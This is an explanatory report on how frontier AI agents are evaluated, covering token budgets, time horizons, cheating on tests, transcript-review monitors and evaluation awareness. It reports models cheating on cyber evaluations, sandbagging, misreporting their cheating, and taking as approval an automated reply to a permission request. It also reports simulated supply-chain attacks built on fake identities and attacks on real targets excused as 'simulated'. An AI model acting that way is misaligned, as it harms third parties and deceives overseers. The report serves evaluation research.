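AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per short task when it tracks progress over time, and to 100 million on its ranges. It keeps the lower limit so it can compare models from different years, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

A fixed token limit understates agents' abilities most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded zero completions for every model. AISI also found that if a task takes an expert ten times as long, an agent needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

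AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the short tasks were solved only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings at roughly 5 points each, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

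To see whether a larger budget would still help, testers can look at the slope of the score at the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* calculates it as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain, in percentage points, for a tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent averages 60% of the steps at 50 million tokens and 63% at 100 million, the slope is about 10. The paper treats anything below 1 as flat. By this measure, all ten models it covers were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million.

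The two curves on The Last Ones are probably flat for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while the newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. In April, AISI found that the earlier version was still improving at the limit. The later finding is based on five runs per model, so a few more successful runs could change the slope.

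The number of attempts matters as much as their length. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, define pass@k as the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ten full attempts use ten times as many tokens as one, so a fairer comparison splits the tokens of one long attempt among ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that ten short attempts solved 60.6% of the questions and one long attempt solved 41.7%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain from using ten short attempts was under 3 percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse that way.

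Feedback also raises scores. When models could resubmit their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, their success rate rose by 25.2 points if the software told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points if it didn't. The cyber tests also told agents whether they had completed the task. Such feedback is fairly realistic for an attacker but wouldn't be for a novice with an untested biological protocol.

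An evaluator who observes genuine successes may claim that the model can do at least this well with the stated scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and feedback. If scores are still rising as the token budget grows, the result isn't the model's best possible performance. A plateau shows only that more tokens wouldn't help with this setup, and a better scaffold or different tools still might.

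### Human baselines and time horizons

A success rate of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. Many evaluators measure difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. They fit a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths and use it to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it achieves a chosen success rate.

AISI calculates time horizons on its short cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. The figure doesn't measure how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can replace an expert for 16 minutes.

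A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the task length doubles, its 50% horizon is eight hours but its 80% horizon is only about three. An 80% horizon from AISI therefore can't be compared directly with a 50% horizon from METR, especially since METR uses software tasks instead of cyberattacks.

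AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Both the timings and the estimates can be wrong. Another expert might be much faster, and leaving out people who give up can make the average too low. If three experts finish a task in 6, 7 and 8 hours and two others quit after 12, the average for those who finished is 7 hours, but most experts would probably need longer. Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always harder for models.

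In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so no single model accounts for the trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

The suite, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours, had become too easy to settle the matter. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six tasks of eight hours or more, as described earlier. GPT-5.5 did as well on five of them and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. An evaluator needs tasks long enough for the success rate to fall in order to locate a horizon. These models' success rates hardly fell, and without the limit AISI could not calculate a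 horizon at all.

Token budgets also affect how quickly models appear to improve. AISI later estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the 12-hour maximum AISI gave for the suite in May and so depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

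### How cheating changes a score

An agent cheats when it reaches the scored result by a route that the task's designers did not intend or that the rules forbid. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. CyberScoop lists the five models in the analysis as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

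More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability alone. AISI's figures count attempts to cheat, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's much lower shares, which count only runs that passed by cheating. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says it knows of no successful cheating that inflated them, though its reviewers may have missed some.

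When cheating is common, the tester's rule for counting it can affect the result more than anything else in the test. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the agent's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while discarding the attempts overstates it if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

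When METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
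| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The last figure is more than 20 times as long. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

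METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied the benchmark results and had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would show more directly how many of them the model could solve without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

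### Reading transcripts and checking the judges

Testers have to check the transcript of what the agent did, as well as its score, to find cheating. The transcript can also explain failures. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 CTF tasks. Some agents refused tasks or gave up early. On difficult tasks, some agents wrote, in around 30% of their messages, that the task in effect could not be solved with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every time. A different prompt or scaffold might fix all these failures.

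Some of these transcripts are as long as a novel, so nobody can read thousands of them. Searching for keywords is quick but unreliable. When Dubois and colleagues searched Cybench transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed refusals that were worded differently. They then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from an honest attempt to a complete refusal, and asked it to classify each transcript.

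An automated judge like this needs a test of its own. Dubois and colleagues compared the model's labels with a researcher's on 400 samples, and 99.0% matched. For the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, they reported an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall R, the share of real cases that the judge flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

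The score is 1 only if the judge makes no errors of either kind. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and the same judge might do much worse at detecting cheating. After reviewing the errors, the team also widened one definition to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it is unsolvable, so a new set of transcripts would be a fairer test of the revised judge. Testers should repeat the validation whenever they change the judging model, because another model may interpret the same definitions differently.

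Judging whether an agent cheated requires knowing what it was supposed to do. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives three different models the transcript, the intended solution, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average confidence was at least 5. A higher threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more cheating.

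Evaluators can't rely on the tested model to report its own cheating. When asked about their cheating, models in AISI's experiments described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning beforehand. AISI therefore used a separate model as a monitor and checked it against cases of cheating that people had already found. This check can't measure how often the monitor misses cases that people also missed, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

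Reading a random sample of the runs that a monitor did not flag gives a better estimate of how many runs involved cheating. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm cheating in 120 of them. The reviewers then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and find cheating in 3, or 1%. That suggests about 98 more cases among the unflagged runs, so the monitor flagged only 120 of roughly 218. The estimate of 98 is very uncertain because it is based on just three cases, and the reviewers would have to read many more unflagged runs to make it more precise.

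## When a model suspects it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It matters only if it changes what the model does, and that change can raise or lower the model's score.

### Cues that reveal a test

A model that has read about capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises will immediately recognise the task of finding a hidden string on a vulnerable server. Other cues come from details that designers overlook, such as a company name with no trace outside the environment or a file server with no old files. Zero Energy, for example, had no real users and no cloud identity provider, according to Help Net Security. An agent could notice such differences, whether or not the Astra models did.

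The same cues can appear in real environments. After losing its target, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that all the machines on a network had started at the same time and took this as a sign of a newly set up exercise, but the machines belonged to an outsider. Dates can also mislead a model, because its training data ends months before anyone uses it. In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, a model assumed that the real year was 2025 and treated evidence of a 2026 date as a sign that the setting was artificial.

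The infrastructure can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, even if the model finds no flaws in the scenario. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

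Several weak cues can together give a model strong evidence that it is being tested. Suppose a cue appears in half of all tests but in only 5% of real tasks, so that seeing it multiplies the odds of a test by ten. If 1 in 100 tasks is a test, one such cue raises the probability of a test to about 9%, two independent cues raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. Removing one of the three would lower it to 50% or below. But if half of all requests to break into a network come from testers, a single cue raises the probability to 91%. Making the details of a simulated environment more realistic therefore helps less when the request itself is unusual outside a test.

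### How testers measure suspicion

The simplest way to measure suspicion is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a related measure, "verbalized metagaming", which covers reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Both measures miss thoughts that the model doesn't write down, and they can miss suspicion expressed in unexpected words. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, so a search for "simulation" would have found nothing, but 87% of its reasoning passages described its targets as part of the exercise.

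Testers can also stop a run and ask the model what it thinks is happening. Anthropic found that the answers depend on the wording: "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The answers also depend on timing, so a tester who asked Mythos 5 only once could have reported almost any level of awareness. Shortly after the model committed itself to publishing its malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. By around its 250th action, the figure was about 15%, and it fell almost to zero after the software replaced the transcript with a summary. After a second summary, it rose again to about 40%.

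Follow-up questions can change the belief they are meant to measure. After Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

A third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, on examples from tests and real use. But the probe may learn to recognise the style of the examples instead of the model's suspicion. Anthropic used a different tool, which compares the activity with what usually precedes a given word. While Mythos 5 was calling its environment simulated, signs of words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in the text, against 8.2% in a comparison sample. This may reflect hidden doubt about whether the environment was simulated, but the difference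 is small and the model could have been unsure of something else.

Researchers should also distinguish whether a model can recognise a test from whether it does so during a run. Anthropic gave fresh copies of its internal research model the evidence that the original had gathered while deciding whether the internet was real. The copies judged 66% of the items to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the original. Questions about isolated transcripts can therefore show what a model is able to notice, but they may not show what it will conclude during a task.

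### How suspicion changes a score

A model that suspects it is being tested may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this only when it recognises a test, its score understates what it could do for a real criminal. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration of a model concealing its capabilities in an artificial setting. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

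Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. An agent that recognises a CTF knows that a solution probably exists, so it has a reason to continue where an attacker on a real network might move to another target. It can also guess what the designer had in mind, which may earn a mark but is useless outside a test. Opus 4.7, for example, reasoned that the creator of its exercise had added one user to a database to be the answer. In a training task that Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 worked out that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the answer key to be wrong.

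In a propensity test, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides evidence of the second pattern. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors.

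This doesn't prove that the belief caused the harm. A model may decide on an attack first and then write that the target is fake to justify it. If so, removing the cues might change the excuse but not the attack rate.

The two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. When they did, they were also less likely to take severely harmful actions. Their lower rates of harm reflect both differences.

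### Why the true rate cannot be recovered

Suppose a model recognises 40% of its test runs. It misbehaves in 2% of those and in 10% of the others. The tester observes

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.068

or 6.8%. If the model would never suspect a test in real use, and the tasks were otherwise alike, its true rate would be 10%. The tester can't work this out from the 6.8% because many other combinations give the same result.

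| Share of runs recognised | Misconduct in recognised runs | Misconduct in other runs | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | n/a | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 2% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 40% | 17% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |

More runs would make the 6.8% more precise but would not show which row is correct. Even if we know that the model recognised 40% of runs as tests, the misconduct rate in the other runs could be anything from 0% to about 11.3%, the rate if all the misconduct occurred there.

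To measure how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the tester has to know which runs the model recognised as tests. In the example, 1,000 runs would include 8 cases of misconduct among the 400 the model recognised and 60 among the 600 it didn't. A tester who knew exactly which runs were recognised would find the 10% misconduct rate in the rest. Now suppose the model mentions its suspicion in only half of the recognised runs, regardless of how it behaves. The tester would wrongly count the other 200 as unrecognised and find 64 cases among 800 runs, or 8%.

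Even if every run is correctly labelled by whether the model recognised it as a test, the runs it failed to recognise may involve different tasks, which may offer more temptation. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning cues about testing to otherwise identical tasks, provided the cues changed only the model's suspicion.

A model can also mistake real work for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of tasks it thinks are simulated and 1% of tasks it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in about 27% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves in about 2.5% of real tasks. The tests overstate the rate in real use more than tenfold, but about three-fifths of the misconduct in real use comes from the 5% of tasks the model mistook for tests.

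### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

AISI's September 2026 test was a simulation based partly on how models had behaved in earlier incidents. GPT-6 Astra had no connection to the real internet, and its cyber classifiers were off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed attacking targets outside the test's scope after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task.

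The simulated outside world included third-party software and a reviewer who accepted or rejected changes to it. Astra examined the software, wrote malicious code and invented identities to submit it under. To win the reviewer's trust, it first contributed harmless code and used other false identities to post supportive comments. The reviewer then accepted the malicious code.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so unclear rules can't explain every case.

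Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employer would be unlikely to answer a request to attack an outside company so vaguely, so the reply may have been both a poor safeguard and another cue that the setting was artificial.

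AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. It concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could "possibly" attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would do so at a rate of 29.2% in real use.

The difference between the models may also reflect how often each recognised the simulation, rather than how inclined each was to attack. Suppose Astra and Sol both attacked in 35% of the runs they considered simulated and 2% of the rest. If Astra recognised 82% of its runs as simulated and Sol only 13%, their attack rates would be about 29% and 6%, close to what AISI observed. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require a reliable record of what each model believed. It is also possible that the two models attempted attacks equally often and Astra was better at completing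 them.

### Changing what the model is told

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the cues that a scenario is real and watching what the model does. In Anthropic's replays, the internal research model stopped 5.5% of the time after seeing a real company's name. It never stopped when researchers replaced the company's details with obviously fictitious ones.

The researchers also inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. The model stopped in every replay when the sentence described the situation as real, and in none when it described the internet as simulated. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate to 14%, so some of the effect may come from the interruption. Inserting a conclusion is also a much stronger intervention than adding evidence, because the model no longer has to interpret anything. The experiment shows that an explicit belief can control this model's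 behaviour, but it doesn't show that realistic surroundings would produce that belief.

In October 2026, AISI published a study of its own July incident, in which agents had attacked a real open-source project. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to identify the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. In some cases, Mythos 5 agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

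AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning is biased towards a conclusion that lets it continue. AISI notes that Mythos 5 wrongly described real targets as simulated but never made the opposite mistake. Random confusion would normally produce both kinds of error, so this pattern supports AISI's explanation if the model also had chances to mistake simulated targets for real ones.

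An outright statement about the public internet did work in Anthropic's replays, perhaps because it was in the latest output Mythos 5 had read, where reminders about scope also worked best. AISI's warning, by contrast, was part of a summary of earlier work.

The target was real in July, but nobody receives the attack in a replay, so the sentence telling the model that it is harming a real person is false, however it is worded. A model that notices this has good reason to ignore the sentence. AISI acknowledges that models may act differently if they know they are in a simulation or a test of their alignment. Its results are still troubling because Mythos 5 had behaved similarly when the target was real, but the replays alone can't show whether the model was indifferent to harm or justifiably doubted that it was harming anyone.

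Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four received the same history, so differences in the signs of realism can't explain the gap. However, the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made, and might have behaved differently with one of their own.

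### Changing the date, the clutter and the instructions

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at AISI, made smaller changes across many more situations. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, a model working as a spam filter could block a security alert about an AI system. The team varied 12 features independently, including the date, the amount of irrelevant material, the model's instructions and whether humans would review its actions. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

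They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misconduct. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so doubling them raises a 10% rate to about 18%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's goals, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or consult someone. The date and the irrelevant material had smaller effects.

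This is some evidence that instructions affect behaviour more than a scenario's surface details do. But the study did not measure whether the models suspected a test. If they recognised almost every scenario as a test regardless of its date, changing the date could have little effect even if recognition strongly affected their behaviour.

Testers can still reduce the mixture problem by measuring how a change to the scenario affects misbehaviour. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves in 2% of recognised runs and 10% of the others. If a conflicting goal doubles the odds of misbehaviour in both groups, the rates rise to about 3.9% and 18.2%, and the observed rate rises from 6.8% to about 12.5%. The tester would calculate that the odds had increased by a factor of 1.95, close to the true factor of 2, without knowing which runs the model had recognised. The method fails if the change also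 makes the model more suspicious. A message threatening to replace the model might do so, because it resembles scenarios from published safety tests.

The first versions of the environments typically produced no misconduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify them until some appeared. A designer who keeps changing a scenario until a model misbehaves may learn mostly about that scenario. To limit this, they tried their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes their comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the final scenarios typical of ordinary use.

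### More realistic tests or evidence from real use

The case for more realistic tests is strongest for rare and serious misconduct. Testers can't wait for an agent to attack a real hospital, but they can run the same simulated scenario hundreds of times. Better realism would also help interpret the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took severely harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. If they no longer took those actions once the obvious signs of a simulation were removed, their conduct would be less worrying.

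Past incidents give designers realistic material, but designers can't use them to predict every future failure. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release checks did not predict what Mythos 5 would do. Anthropic now tests for this. It also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which at least shows that the simulation could detect the behaviour.

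Training models on very convincing simulations could also make realistic details weaker evidence that a situation is real. During one incident, Mythos 5 described the actual internet as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic could not establish that training had caused the later incident. Training a model to respect the same limits in simulations and in reality would reduce the damage when it mistakes one for the other.

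Records of real use avoid many of these difficulties because the users, files and consequences are real. They can also reveal failures that no designer thought of, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question". But a failure may have hurt somebody by the time it appears, and monitors can miss it. If reviewers find no serious misconduct in 10,000 comparable sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Ordinary sessions also rarely give a model the opportunities for misconduct that worry testers most, and providers' safeguards block some of the behaviour that would reveal a model's tendencies.

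OpenAI now states in its account of GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, and that its checks can't confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness.

Testers can start from a record of real work and have a model choose only the next action, without carrying it out. Everything the model has read up to that point is real, so it contains no invented companies or simulated colleagues that could reveal the test. The method works best for decisions that a single action reveals, such as whether to open a private file. For a longer attack, the tester has to simulate the results of each action, which gradually brings back signs that the environment is artificial.
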